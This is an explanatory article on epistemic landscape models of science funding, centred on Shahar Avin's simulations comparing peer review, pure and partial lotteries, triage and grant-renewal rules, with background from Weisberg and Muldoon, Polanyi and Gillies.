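# Epistemic landscape models of research funding: peer review, grant lotteries and the funding of AI alignment research

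## What is an epistemic landscape, and why add a funder to it?

An epistemic landscape is a model of research on a single scientific topic. Each possible project is a point on a map, similar projects lie close together, and the height of a point is the value of the result the project would yield. Philosophers of science use these maps in computer simulations to study how researchers should divide themselves among the possible projects. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Shahar Avin added a funding body to the model and compared several ways of awarding grants, including peer review and a lottery. Anyone who funds research faces a similar choice, including the philanthropists who fund work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

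Epistemic landscapes are adapted from biology, where Sewall Wright in 1932 pictured genotypes as points in a landscape whose height was fitness (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015, *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*). *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) applies the idea to research. Its landscape covers one topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference. Each point is an approach to that topic, which consists of a research question and the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories a team would use to study it. Weisberg and Muldoon call the height "significance". Scientists want truths that matter, and true statements alone are easy to produce, since every null result in a laboratory is one. Avin defines the height as the value that a society, given its notions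 of wellbeing, would see in a project's results if the project were completed.

One of Weisberg and Muldoon's example topics is how young children play pretend. Suppose that projects on this topic differ in only two ways, the age of the children and the number of playmates. The landscape is then a grid, here with invented values for significance:

| Playmates | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 | Age 8 |
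|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| One | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Two | 15 | 35 | 55 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Three | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 40 | 60 |

Researchers in Avin's model move over such a grid by hill-climbing. When a team finishes a project, it compares that project with the eight around it and moves to the most valuable of the nine. A team that begins with two-year-olds playing alone (10) goes next to three-year-olds with one playmate (40), and then to four-year-olds with two playmates (55). It stops there because every neighbouring project is worth less. The best project on the map, worth 90, is four columns away, and every route to it crosses the studies of five-year-olds, none of which is worth more than 15.

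Real projects differ in far more than two respects. Avin notes that moving between distant peaks is easier when there are more dimensions to move in, so a two-dimensional model makes the trap look worse than it is. He adds that the problem shrinks if the population can change. A funder can bring in somebody new, far from the existing teams, who can reach a hill that those teams would not have found.

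The team on the 55 is exploiting what it knows. Exploitation is work on theories and methods that have already proved valuable, and exploration is the search for new ones. According to Avin, a community that explores too little ends up with the best of a poor set of theories, while one that explores too much spends its limited resources on poorly vetted ideas instead of advancing the good ones it has.

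### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon asked which habits of individual scientists strike a good balance. They built a grid of 101 by 101 points with two hills on an otherwise flat plain, scattered simulated scientists over the plain, and gave each one of three rules. "Controls" climb without regard to anyone else. "Followers" move to a better neighbouring approach if others have already tried one. "Mavericks" prefer neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking 6,075 rounds on average when they succeeded. Ten mavericks found both in 99 per cent of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12 per cent of runs, because most of them circled on the plain along their own or one another's trails. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of all significant approaches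 that somebody had visited. This reached 90 per cent after 200 rounds with 400 mavericks, but levelled off at 17 per cent with 400 followers. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised it to 28 per cent, more than the mavericks could have added by themselves, because their trails led followers on to the hills.

Weisberg and Muldoon concluded from this that a good community mixes many followers with a few mavericks. The simulations alone do not support that conclusion, since pure populations of mavericks did best. It also requires the premise that a maverick costs more than a follower, having no techniques or equipment to borrow. The premise is plausible, but the model does not include cost. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, read the model as implying that everyone should explore, attributed this to implausible modelling choices, and built an alternative in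 which a division of labour is beneficial, with one restriction. Alexander and colleagues found errors in the computer code for two of the three rules. The controls, for instance, should have walked in straight lines across the plain but stood still 98 per cent of the time. Avin wrote his own code, so those errors do not affect his results.

### The missing funder

Research costs nothing in Weisberg and Muldoon's model. Every scientist can move in every round if the rule calls for it, and nobody has to ask for money. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge this, explaining that their model tracks only exploration because tracking exploitation would have required them to put a price on research. Once research has a price, somebody has to decide which scientists get the money.

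Avin's complaint applies to the whole line of work that the philosopher Philip Kitcher began in 1990. Kitcher showed that scientists who chase credit can serve the collective search for truth better than scientists who each pursue the truth directly, because the hope of credit sends some of them to less crowded projects. Later models varied the rewards, the links between scientists and how scientists learn from one another. The resulting advice was to share credit equally among contributors, reserve it for the first to make a discovery, limit contact between groups, or pay mavericks extra. All of this advice assumes that scientists decide for themselves which research gets done.

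Avin objects that this is at best partly true in academic science. There are more aspiring researchers and possible projects than funders can support, and a proposal that isn't funded usually never becomes a project. Avin accepts that scientists keep some freedom. They write the proposals, though they consider what might win funding, and once they have a grant they control their own work until it runs out. The older models still apply within that period, but they leave out the selection that comes before it.

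Funders usually select projects by grant peer review. In the standard procedure, as Gillies (2014) describes it in *Selecting applications for funding*, a funding body invites applications and sends each one to referees who work in the field, usually two. A committee then reads the applications and the referees' reports and decides. Where there is money for many grants, the funder starts with the proposal that the reviewers rate highest and works down until the money runs out (Avin, 2018, *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*). The National Institutes of Health in the United States spent about 80 per cent of its budget on nearly 50,000 competitive grants, according to figures that Gillies takes from a 2013 book by the economist Mariana Mazzucato.

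Grant reviewers have a harder task than journal referees because they have to forecast what a project will find, while referees have a finished paper in front of them. Avin therefore distinguishes between a project's impact and its merit. A project has high impact if it turns out to yield significant truths, and high merit if people predict beforehand that it will. A peer-review panel can only choose projects by merit, and defenders and critics of peer review disagree about how closely merit tracks impact.

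### Polanyi and Gillies on the cost of a wrong rejection

The classic defence comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, listed three criteria of scientific merit:

- Plausibility: the work must look sound in the light of current knowledge. Under this heading journals turn away cranks and frauds, and sometimes serious papers whose conclusions seem wrong.
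- Scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject.
- Originality, which Polanyi measured by the surprise a discovery causes among scientists.

Requiring research to be plausible and valuable pushes researchers to conform, while rewarding originality encourages them to dissent. Polanyi thought science needed this tension. For a funder, Avin argues, it means that the more original a project is, the harder it is for anybody to judge whether it is plausible.

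Polanyi wanted grants to follow scientific opinion, with preference for "the most promising scientists and subjects". He admitted that this opinion can be wrong and may then suppress original work of high merit for a time. "But these risks have to be taken", he wrote, since only the discipline of a shared opinion keeps out "cranks and dabblers". He believed that without such an authority, research stagnates and people build reputations on empty boasts. His example was a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing improbably large energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them anyway, and as far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by doing so.

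He also answered the worry that no scientist understands more than a small part of science. Each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, he argued, so chains of overlapping competence run from astronomy to medicine and hold everyone to similar standards. This works for topics that somebody already studies. It gives much less reason to trust reviewers on a project far from everybody's specialism, and the most original proposals are often like this.

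Donald Gillies, a philosopher at University College London, weighs the risks the other way. He first criticised the British Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels graded the past work of university departments. Gillies (2006), in *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing*, distinguished two errors. A Type I error withdraws money from a research programme that would have produced excellent results. A Type II error keeps paying for one that never produces any. He asks the reader to imagine four programmes aimed at the same problem, of which only the third, with few supporters, will succeed. If the funder cancels the third, everything it spends on the other three is wasted. If it adds a fifth, futile programme, it spends a little more and the problem still gets solved. Gillies made the same case at greater length in a 2008 book, *How Should Research be Organised?* A Times Higher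 Education review with the same title summarises the charge against the exercise as being that, in preventing poor research, it also prevents groundbreaking advances.

His most striking case is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Between 1841 and 1846, 9.92 per cent of patients died in the clinic where medical students trained, against 3.88 per cent in the clinic for student midwives. Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to their patients and made everyone disinfect their hands. In 1848 the death rate in the medical students' clinic was 1.27 per cent. Most of the medical profession still rejected his theory, and hospital infections went on killing patients for decades.

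The case shows how much harm a Type I error can do, but it is little evidence of how common such errors are. Gillies chose his examples knowing how they ended, and Semmelweis's colleagues were judging results, not a research proposal. Gillies also concedes that most people who reject the ruling view of their field really are cranks. So his disagreement with Polanyi is partly about how many dull or hopeless projects a funder has to support for each great one, and how much the great one is worth. Neither man offers an estimate. With a simulation, a modeller can make such assumptions explicit and calculate their consequences, but still has to choose the numbers.

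In 2014 Gillies turned to grants and argued that even competent, well-meaning reviewers can be expected to make Type I errors. Nearly all researchers, he argues, believe that their own approach is the best one, which he calls "researcher narcissism". If one researcher in ten works on a minority approach, two referees picked at random will both come from that minority about one time in a hundred, and neither will about four times in five. This biases review against minority programmes, even if no reviewer intends it. Applicants notice the bias and propose the orthodox project even when they have more faith in another.

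Gillies points to Harald zur Hausen, who suspected in the 1970s that a papilloma virus caused cervical cancer, when most of the field was looking for a herpes virus. When he criticised the herpes theory at a conference in 1972, the audience responded with stony silence. He won a Nobel prize for this work in 2008. His university had paid for it, so he did not have to persuade a review panel. Gillies claims that a panel would probably have refused him, which is a reasonable conjecture.

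### Pure and partial lotteries

Gillies proposes choosing applications at random, an idea he had only in 2012, after the book. His funder would check that each application falls within the field of the grant and that the applicants have proper research training. It would then draw lots among those that pass, for example by rolling a die if there are six. He also expects this to save money, since each hour of actual research costs about 11 per cent more when researchers spend a tenth of their time on reviewing. The training check is meant to keep out Polanyi's cranks, but it is a weaker filter than Polanyi's because it ignores the plausibility of the idea. A well-trained scientist with a hopeless project has the same chance as anyone else in the draw.

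This is close to a pure lottery, in which every candidate has the same chance of funding and nobody assesses promise. In a partial lottery, reviewers judge the proposals first, and chance decides only among some of them. Justice Everywhere's *Funding Research Randomly* describes a version in which a committee rejects the weakest applications and the funder picks at random from the rest. In another, which Avin quotes from a 2011 study of Australian medical grants by Graves and colleagues, the panel funds the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly worst, and uses a lottery for those it finds hard to tell apart.

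The two kinds of lottery address different complaints. Drawing lots among proposals that a panel cannot rank against each other reduces argument and removes favouritism in borderline cases, but it does not help an unorthodox project that the panel has already rejected. Gillies wants to give such projects a chance, which requires holding the draw before anyone judges their promise. The lottery in Avin's simulations is pure in this sense. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin 2018) describes how funders in New Zealand and Germany now draw lots as one part of a longer selection process, so a result for the simulated lottery does not transfer directly to theirs.

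## How does Avin's funding model work?

Avin's model covers fifty simulated years of research on one topic. Each year some grants end, the researchers who held them apply again alongside newcomers, and a funder picks the winners. The model adds up the significance of every finished project. Avin runs the simulation under different funding rules to see which produces the highest total.

The idea goes back to Avin's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Breaking the grant cycle* (2014). He argues there that nobody, including scientific peers, can know enough about a project's potential when deciding whether to fund it, because many factors contribute to that potential and they keep changing. He concluded from his simulations that a lottery would choose better than peer review in a significant subset of cases. He then sketched a mixture of the two, which he said is closer to current practice than it may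 seem. A book chapter followed in 2015, and in October 2016 Avin posted a preprint, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*. The journal article, published online in November 2017 and in print in 2019, contains the fullest version of the model, with five funding rules instead of the preprint's four.

### The landscape

Each run begins with a flat grid. The program picks a random point, a random height and a random width in each of the two directions, and places a Gaussian hill there, which is a smooth mound with the profile of a bell curve. A hill centred on the point (a, b) adds

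h · exp( −(x − a)² / 2s² − (y − b)² / 2t² )

to the significance of the project at (x, y), where h sets the height of the hill and s and t set its widths. Where hills overlap, their heights add up. Once all the hills are in place, the program rescales the whole landscape so that its highest point has a value chosen in advance.

In the article, Avin varies the size of the grid but keeps one hill for every 100 points and one researcher for every 200. A grid of 100 by 100 points therefore has 100 hills and 50 researchers. This landscape is much more rugged than Weisberg and Muldoon's, which had two hills on a grid of about the same size. In the preprint, the number of researchers grew more slowly than the number of points, so larger landscapes also had fewer researchers per point. A difference between small and large landscapes could therefore have come from either their size or their density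 of researchers.

Avin's model gives a topic 10,000 possible projects. He takes a topic to be everything that one review panel at the National Institutes of Health considers, such as the search for new cancer therapies. This is broader than Weisberg and Muldoon had in mind, and he thinks 10,000 is, if anything, too low for a topic this broad.

Avin sets the heights, widths and positions at random because he had no evidence favouring particular values. He therefore generates a new landscape for every run, and for the main comparisons he averages five runs for each funding rule.

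### A year in the model

The first researchers start at random points, each with a grant that has between two and seven years to run. One simulated researcher stands for a person or a small group. Every year the program goes through the same steps:

1. Each running grant gets one year shorter.
2. Researchers whose grants have run out finish their projects, and the program adds the significance of those projects to the total.
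3. Each of these researchers proposes the most significant project in the 3 by 3 square around the old one.
4. Newcomers appear at random points on the grid and propose the projects at those points.
5. The funder chooses from the combined pool. The winners start work, and everybody else leaves the simulation.

Every funded project in the model succeeds, so a bad choice by the funder produces a finished project of little value. The third step is the hill-climbing of the earlier models at a slower pace. A turn in those models represented a few months, while Avin's researchers move only when a grant ends. He concedes that this rule is naive compared with those of the followers and mavericks in earlier work. He defends it because one step on his grid is already a large change of project, which would require new equipment and new habits in a laboratory. Researchers who lose their funding also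 leave after only a few steps, so a cleverer rule for choosing the next step would matter less.

With 50 researchers and an average grant of five years, about ten grants end each year. The program then adds about forty newcomers to bring the pool of candidates up to 50, and the funder awards as many grants as have just ended, a success rate of 20 per cent. (Grants last from two to seven years, and the plain average of 4.5 would make the rate 22 per cent.) Avin notes that this is generous compared with some real funders and close to the rate at many. He reports elsewhere that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, for example, funded 21 per cent of the proposals it received in March 2012.

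At ten projects a year, the community finishes about 500 projects in the simulation's fifty years. That is only a twentieth of the landscape, so the choice of where to work matters throughout.

Like most real funders, the simulated funder is passive. It selects from the proposals it receives and cannot commission a project in a neglected area of the landscape. It also does not consider how crowded an area already is. Avin left out a rule that rewards spreading researchers out because he was not sure a real funder could measure diversity well enough to apply one.

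### What the reviewers can see

At first, reviewers know nothing about the landscape. When a project starts, the points around it become visible, and they stay visible after the project ends. Reviewers know the exact current significance of every visible project and nothing about the rest.

In most of the article's simulations, the vision range is two steps. The program draws a circle with a radius of two and a half steps around each new project, which covers 21 points, a five-by-five square without its corners. The 50 original researchers therefore make at most 1,050 of the 10,000 points visible. A newcomer at a random point has roughly a one in ten chance of being visible in the first round, and that chance rises as projects accumulate.

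A researcher who applies for a second grant is always visible, because the new project is at most one step (possibly diagonal) from the last, so the visibility test can only exclude newcomers. Gillies complained that reviewers favour familiar ideas. In this model, that preference also benefits existing grant holders, even though the reviewers have no personal loyalties.

In the preprint, reviewers could see only one step away, the same 3 by 3 square in which researchers move. A referee for the article pointed out that the comparison between funding rules might depend heavily on this distance. In response, Avin let reviewers see two steps and tried to justify that choice. He argued that if one step is a sizeable change of project, and as far as a laboratory can comfortably go, reviewers should be able to judge somewhat beyond it.

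Avin then checks this two-step cut-off against an experiment on grant reviewers by Boudreau and colleagues, in which scores fell steeply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new. He supposes that a researcher's next project shares 50 to 70 per cent of its content with the last one, so projects two steps apart share 25 to 50 per cent. For three steps he gives 6 to 25 per cent, and concludes that peer review would hardly ever fund a project so far away. But cubing 50 to 70 per cent, as his method requires, gives about 13 to 34 per cent. Most of that range is below the 30 per cent of familiar terms at which scores fell steeply, so a cut-off after two steps remains reasonable, though the margin is thinner than with Avin's figures.

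Visibility is all or nothing, so the simulated panel knows more than a real one about some projects and less about others. Real panels never know the exact value of a familiar project, and they never gather everything that past and present researchers have learned, as the simulated panel does. But a real reviewer usually has some idea about a project three steps away. Avin would have preferred estimates that get worse with distance, through a mixture of random error and prejudice against novelty. He left this for later work because keeping several versions of the landscape at once would have required too much computation.

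### The five funding rules

All five rules work on the same landscape and differ only in step five of the yearly routine.

- *best* funds the most significant proposals, whether or not they are visible.
- *best_visible* discards the proposals that are not visible and funds the most significant of those that remain. This is Avin's stand-in for peer review.
- *lotto* draws the winners from the whole pool, with the same chance for each candidate.
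- *triage* gives half the grants to the most significant visible proposals and draws the other half at random from the proposals that are not visible.
- *oldboys* renews everyone's grant and admits no newcomers.

No funder could follow *best*, and Avin includes it as an ideal to measure the others against. It does not guarantee the maximum, because it is based on what a project would be worth if finished today, and that value may have fallen by the time the grant ends. It also treats each proposal separately, so it can fund several teams next to one another on the same hill.

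Under the rule *oldboys*, the population of researchers never changes, as in the models before Avin's. The rule can't favor the most able scientists, because Avin gives all researchers the same ability. It allows the most hill-climbing, since everyone takes a new step after every grant for fifty years. Under *lotto* there is very little climbing, because a returning researcher has the same one in five chance of a grant as a newcomer. About four grants in five therefore go to newcomers, who start at random points.

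Avin added *triage* in the article because *lotto* ignores what reviewers know, even when a project is close to finished work and they know everything about it. He compares *triage* to how some funding agencies spend most of their money through ordinary peer review and set some aside for high-risk research, although they usually choose the high-risk projects by peer review too.

The name *triage* can mislead, because Avin's 2018 policy paper uses it for ordinary panel review, in which the fate of middling proposals is close to chance. Reviewers have assessed those proposals and cannot separate them, as in most partial lotteries. The simulated *triage* instead draws at random among proposals that reviewers are unable to assess at all, so a good result for it is no more direct evidence for partial lotteries than a good result for *lotto*.

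### How significance changes

If significance never changed, each researcher with secure funding would climb the nearest hill, stop at the top, and add the same amount to the total with every further grant. Avin calls this unrealistic, since repeating a discovery is worth little, so he introduces three processes that change the landscape as researchers work on it.

He calls the first one "winner takes it all". When a researcher finishes a project, its significance drops to zero. The team in the pretend-play example had finished projects worth 10 and 40 before it got stuck on the one worth 55. In Avin's model, the 55 also drops to zero once the team has finished it, so the best project within reach is worth 35, and the next is worth 30. The team now moves on, but it spends its later grants on the remaining projects on the same hill.

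A model by Pöyhönen has a similar process, but it removes only part of a project's significance. Avin attributes the difference to the length of a turn. A few months of work are unlikely to exhaust a project, but several years might.

The second process, "reduced novelty", follows a major discovery, meaning a finished project whose significance exceeds a set threshold (70 per cent of the landscape's highest point in Avin's model). Similar projects then lose some of their significance because they are less original, and originality is one of Polanyi's three criteria of merit. If a rival on a similar project makes the discovery first, a team that already has a grant will finish a project worth less than when the funder chose it. In the preprint, Avin likens this to what scientists call scooping.

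Major discoveries also trigger the third process, "new avenues", in which a new hill of random shape appears at a random point on the map.

Avin's example of a new avenue is the discovery of DNA's structure. In a footnote, he says that Erwin Chargaff's work affected the perceived value of an experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, which in turn affected the significance of James Watson and Francis Crick's work. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues had shown that DNA could make harmless bacteria deadly. According to PLOS's DNA Science blog, they destroyed either the protein or the DNA of a deadly strain and found that only the loss of DNA stopped the change. Many biologists still doubted that genes were made of DNA, because they thought it was a monotonous repetition of four chemical units, or bases. Chargaff weakened that objection by measuring the bases and finding that their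 proportions differed between species. When Hershey and Chase reported in 1952 that viruses infect bacteria by injecting DNA, biologists were more receptive, and knowing DNA's structure became far more valuable.

Chargaff's measurements also helped Watson and Crick directly. He had found as much adenine as thymine in DNA, and as much guanine as cytosine. Macmillan's *Who were the major players in the discovery* explains that Watson and Crick used a model to show that an adenine–thymine pair is exactly as long as a guanine–cytosine pair, so either fits inside a helix of uniform width.

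The case is good evidence that one result can raise the value of another project. Part of the change was in scientists' opinion of DNA, which counts in this model because Avin defines significance as a society's shared evaluation of a project, not as an objective quantity. The case is weaker evidence that hills rise at random places. The three projects used very different methods (chemical analysis, experiments with viruses and model-building), but all were about DNA. On a map where distance measures how different two projects are, Watson and Crick's hill may have been some way from Chargaff's work, but its location was probably related to it.

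The location matters because "reduced novelty" lowers the ground around a discovery, while "new avenues" raises it somewhere else. Both changes favour a funder that reaches distant parts of the map, and on a large landscape a new hill will usually rise where reviewers cannot see it. Avin admits that his model implicitly favours diversity in this way. He thinks both processes are well supported by history and theory, but says more research is needed on how common and how strong they are.

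### One funding round worked by hand

A single round with invented numbers shows how the five rules differ. Suppose that the funder has two grants and five candidates. (The success rate is then 40 per cent, twice Avin's, which keeps the sums short.)

| Candidate | Status | Visible to reviewers? | Significance of the proposed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returning | Yes | 40 |
| B | Returning | Yes | 25 |
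| C | New | Yes | 30 |
| D | New | No | 90 |
| E | New | No | 5 |

The *best* strategy funds D and A, for a total of 130. Under *best_visible*, reviewers cannot judge D or E, so they fund A and C, for a total of 70. The *oldboys* strategy funds A and B, for a total of 65.

The other two rules involve chance, so their totals are averages over many draws. Under *lotto*, each candidate has a two in five chance of funding, so the average total is two fifths of the five projects' combined value of 190, or 76. Under *triage*, the first grant goes to A, the best visible candidate, for 40. The second goes to D or E with equal probability and adds 47.5 on average, for a total of 87.5.

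Here both rules with a random draw beat peer review. Now suppose D's project is worth 50 instead of 90, and everything else stays the same.

| Rule | Who receives the grants | Total if D is worth 90 | Total if D is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *best* | D and A | 130 | 90 |
| *best_visible* | A and C | 70 | 70 |
| *lotto* | Any two of the five | 76 on average | 60 on average |
| *triage* | A, and either D or E | 87.5 on average | 67.5 on average |
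| *oldboys* | A and B | 65 | 65 |

D is still the best of the five projects, and peer review still misses it. But *best_visible* now does better than either lottery, because missing a good project loses less value than not using what reviewers know.

*triage* takes a grant away from C, whose project is worth 30, and gives it to a random candidate whom reviewers cannot see. It beats peer review if such candidates' projects are worth more than 30 on average, which in this example requires D's to be worth more than 55. *lotto* also gives up the certain grant to A, so it beats peer review only if D's project is worth more than 75.

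The averages also don't show how much a single round depends on luck. With D at 90, *lotto* draws one of ten equally likely pairs. The four pairs that include D yield more than the 70 from peer review, five yield less, and one yields the same. So although the lottery has the higher average, in any single round it is more likely to do worse than peer review than better. *triage* yields either 130 or 45, with even odds.

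Much of the model's behaviour comes from what happens after a funding round. Suppose the highest point on this landscape is worth 100. If D wins a grant, the area around the project becomes visible at once, so reviewers can judge the follow-up when D applies again. D's result, at 90, also counts as a major discovery, so unlike A's result, at 40, it lowers the value of similar projects and raises a new hill elsewhere. If D does not win, D leaves the simulation, and the chance that a particular newcomer lands on the same point of a 100 by 100 grid is one in 10,000. A newcomer may still land elsewhere on the same hill, but under *best_visible* they face the same obstacle until a nearby project has made the hill visible.

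### What the model leaves out

The researchers in Avin's model differ only in where they are and how long their grants have to run. Talent and experience make no difference to a project's result. Avin justifies this by limiting the model to funders that choose projects and not people, as the National Institutes of Health does by policy. He says that his results do not extend to funders like the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that openly prefers to back people. Even a funder of projects has reasons to renew grants, though. Researchers who continue in a field have unwritten know-how and facilities they can reuse, and the prospect of a stable career attracts people to research. Avin mentions these reasons but leaves them out of the model. Adding them would help *oldboys* and *best_visible*, the rules that keep researchers longest.

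Researchers in the model also never talk to one another. They share nothing until a grant ends, and they don't look into neighbouring projects. Earlier modellers had focused almost entirely on such interactions between scientists. Avin leaves them out to test whether the choice of funding rule matters even when scientists influence each other only through the funder and the landscape. In reality, conversation would spread knowledge of a promising area before the first grant there had ended, and it could also draw more people to the same hill.

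The model also simplifies newcomers by placing them at random points on the landscape. Avin concedes that the history of a field, a scientist's training and social networks would all influence what a newcomer proposes. If most new researchers start close to their supervisors' work, a lottery among them will explore less than *lotto* does in the simulation. Real applicants may also tailor their proposals to the funding rule. Gillies expects them to play safe when they face reviewers, and a lottery might free them to propose what they believe in. But the simulated newcomers propose the same mixture of projects under every rule.

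Finally, writing a proposal takes no time away from research in the model, even for the forty or so candidates a year who go unfunded. Avin summarises a survey by Herbert and colleagues of scientists who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took 38 days to prepare on average. All the proposals in that round took an estimated 550 working years, and the salaries for that time came to 14 per cent of the council's funding budget. At a success rate of one in five, that is about 190 days of writing for every grant awarded. A lottery would save much of this time only if it asked for shorter proposals, which is easier when nobody has to rank them. Including application time in the model would therefore probably help *lotto*, and would help *triage* less, since reviewers would still have to rank the visible proposals for half of the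 grants.

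## When did random allocation beat peer review in the simulations?

In Avin's simulations, a lottery collected more significance than peer review when the landscape measured at least 100 by 100 points and reviewers could judge projects no more than two or three steps from earlier work. The mixed rule *triage* stayed ahead of peer review even when reviewers saw further. The results come from six experiments:

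| Experiment | Processes that change the landscape | Grid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Winner takes it all" only | Several sizes | Total significance under four rules |
| 2 | All three | Several sizes | Total significance under four rules |
| 3 | One, then all three | Several sizes | Total significance with *triage* added |
| 4 | All three | 150 by 150 | Total significance at different vision ranges |
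| 5 | One, then all three | 150 by 150 | Spread of individual contributions |
| 6 | All three | 150 by 150 | Likelihood that a researcher's grant is renewed |

Each simulation covers fifty years, with one hill for every 100 points and one researcher for every 200 points. In the first four experiments, Avin ran each rule five times and compared the average totals. He describes the differences in words, without percentages or statistical tests. With so few runs, only large differences would be statistically significant. To pass the usual 5 per cent test, two averages would have to differ by about one and a half times the standard deviation, which measures how much a rule's total varies from run to run.

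### From one changing process to three

The first experiment stays close to the older models, since only finished projects lose their significance. As one would expect, *best*, the ideal benchmark, collected the most significance, though its lead over the runner-up varied. A project nearly always keeps its value until somebody finishes it, so a funder that picks the most valuable proposals gets the value it selected them for.

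The second experiment adds "reduced novelty" and "new avenues", the two processes that follow a major discovery. On large landscapes, *lotto* now did about as well as *best*, and much better than *best_visible*, the stand-in for peer review. Avin calls the totals of *best* and *lotto* similar "within simulation variability". The five runs showed no clear difference between them, but a modest one may exist.

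The third experiment adds *triage*, which was meant to explore as *lotto* does while still using reviewers' knowledge. On large landscapes with all three processes, its total was again similar to those of *best* and *lotto*. Although reviewers' knowledge guided half of the grants under *triage*, any gain over a pure lottery was too small to detect in five runs.

Avin sees similarities between *triage* and "focal randomisation", which Brezis proposed in 2007 for government funding of research and development. Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, describes a partial lottery, which draws lots only among proposals that reviewers have read and disagree about.

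*A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) presents another landscape model, which incorporates data from scientific publications and empirical studies of peer review. On a landscape that changes over time, pure and modified lotteries performed about as well as perfect selection, much as in the second experiment. This makes the tie between *lotto* and *best* less likely to be an accident of Avin's settings, although both models use the same kind of landscape.

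### How far reviewers had to see

The fourth experiment tests how far reviewers must see before peer review beats a lottery. The visible circle around each new project grows quickly with the vision range. The middle two columns of the table below follow from the size of the circle and the density of researchers, and the last column gives Avin's findings.

| Vision range | Points in each circle | Average share of the landscape visible at the start | Rules that beat *best_visible* |
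|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 21 | 10% | *lotto* and *triage* |
| Three steps | 37 | 17% | *lotto* and *triage* |
| Four steps | 69 | 29% | *triage* |
| Five steps | 97 | 38% | *triage* |

Avin does not say how *lotto* compares with *best_visible* when reviewers can see four or five steps away, only that longer sight may call some of his earlier results into question. *Triage* would hold up better than *lotto* because half of its grants also benefit when reviewers see further.

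Avin also writes that selection by merit does best if reviewers can see everything. That was true in the first experiment. But a peer-review panel that sees everything is the same as *best*, and *best* only matched *lotto* in the fourth experiment, which had all three processes on a large landscape. Under those conditions, letting reviewers see more of the landscape would probably bring peer review level with the lottery but not far beyond it.

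### Why simulated peer review did badly

The funder awards the same number of grants under every rule and every project succeeds, so one rule can beat another only if its average project is worth more on completion. Under *lotto*, about four in five grants go to newcomers at random points, so the average project is worth only somewhat more than a random point on the map. When *best_visible* does worse than *lotto*, the projects that reviewers chose must have been worth less on completion, on average, than projects chosen almost at random, even though the reviewers knew each project's exact value when they chose it.

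This is partly because the simulated reviewers have few projects to choose from. On a 100 by 100 grid with a vision range of two steps, they can see all of the ten or so returning researchers but, early in the simulation, only about four of the forty newcomers. Reviewers therefore fill ten places from 14 candidates. Of the forty applicants they turn down, 36 are rejected because no reviewer can judge their projects, and only four because their projects are worth less.

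At least six of the ten winners in such a round must be returning researchers. Each has just reduced a project's value to zero and can move only one step away from it, even if nothing valuable is left nearby. At a vision range of five steps, reviewers can see about 15 newcomers and choose from 25 candidates, which helps to explain why peer review does better when reviewers see further.

Under peer review, the range of projects that can win funding widens slowly, because reviewers only fund projects inside the area they can already see. A lottery spreads researchers out much faster, giving grants to about 400 newcomers at random points on this grid over fifty years. By the end, roughly 60 per cent of the landscape lies within two steps of a past or present project, up from 10 per cent at the start.

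Because so few newcomers are visible, *best_visible* is a poor model of a panel that receives many good proposals from its own field. Such a panel can reject far more than four proposals on merit. *best_visible* more closely resembles a panel whose applicants nearly all come from unfamiliar specialisms.

### Renewal against exploration

*best_visible* should therefore renew many grants, and it did in the sixth experiment. Avin measured renewal because a funder may want a high renewal rate for its own sake, even if the research suffers. When the value of research is hard to assess, the funder may justify its budget by praising whatever it has already paid for.

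In the simulation, the two aims conflicted. *oldboys*, which renews every grant by design, and *best_visible* had high renewal rates but collected relatively little significance. *lotto*, *triage* and *best* had low renewal rates and collected more. A researcher under *lotto* has a one in five chance of renewal, and so finishes 1.25 projects on average before leaving, compared with about ten under *oldboys*.

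The low renewal rate under *best* is the most informative of these results because the rule does not favour newcomers or use a lottery. It funds the most valuable proposals, and it often replaces researchers because forty random points usually include some worth more than the next step from a finished project.

Avin takes this as a counterargument to the view that experienced scientists are better placed to start new projects. He argues that newcomers have no earlier intellectual or material investments, so they are more likely to take up new or neglected topics. But a funder cannot use these results to decide how much continuity to give up, because the model leaves out the benefits of experience.

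Replacing people also brings exploration only if the new people start somewhere else. In *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, Sakamoto objects that Avin seems to consider only newcomers from other disciplines.

### Can reviewers at least prevent bad grants?

Long-run totals may not reassure a funder that has to defend its spending every year. A referee for the article suggested that random allocation might produce more in total, but that individual grants might be too risky. Avin responded with the fifth experiment, which compares how much individual researchers' results vary under each rule.

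With "winner takes it all" as the only process, the worry was justified, because *best_visible* better guaranteed a minimum quality than *lotto* did. With all three processes, Avin says at one point that this advantage disappeared and at another that it was small and came with a large loss of significance. Either way, the reviewers offered much less protection once major discoveries could change the value of other projects.

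The likely cause is the delay between the award and the result, during which a rival's discovery can devalue the project that reviewers chose. Avin suggests that such changes may be a reason in principle not to govern science one project at a time. A comparison on one size of landscape is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, and he presents the suggestion as a reason for more research on how merit changes.

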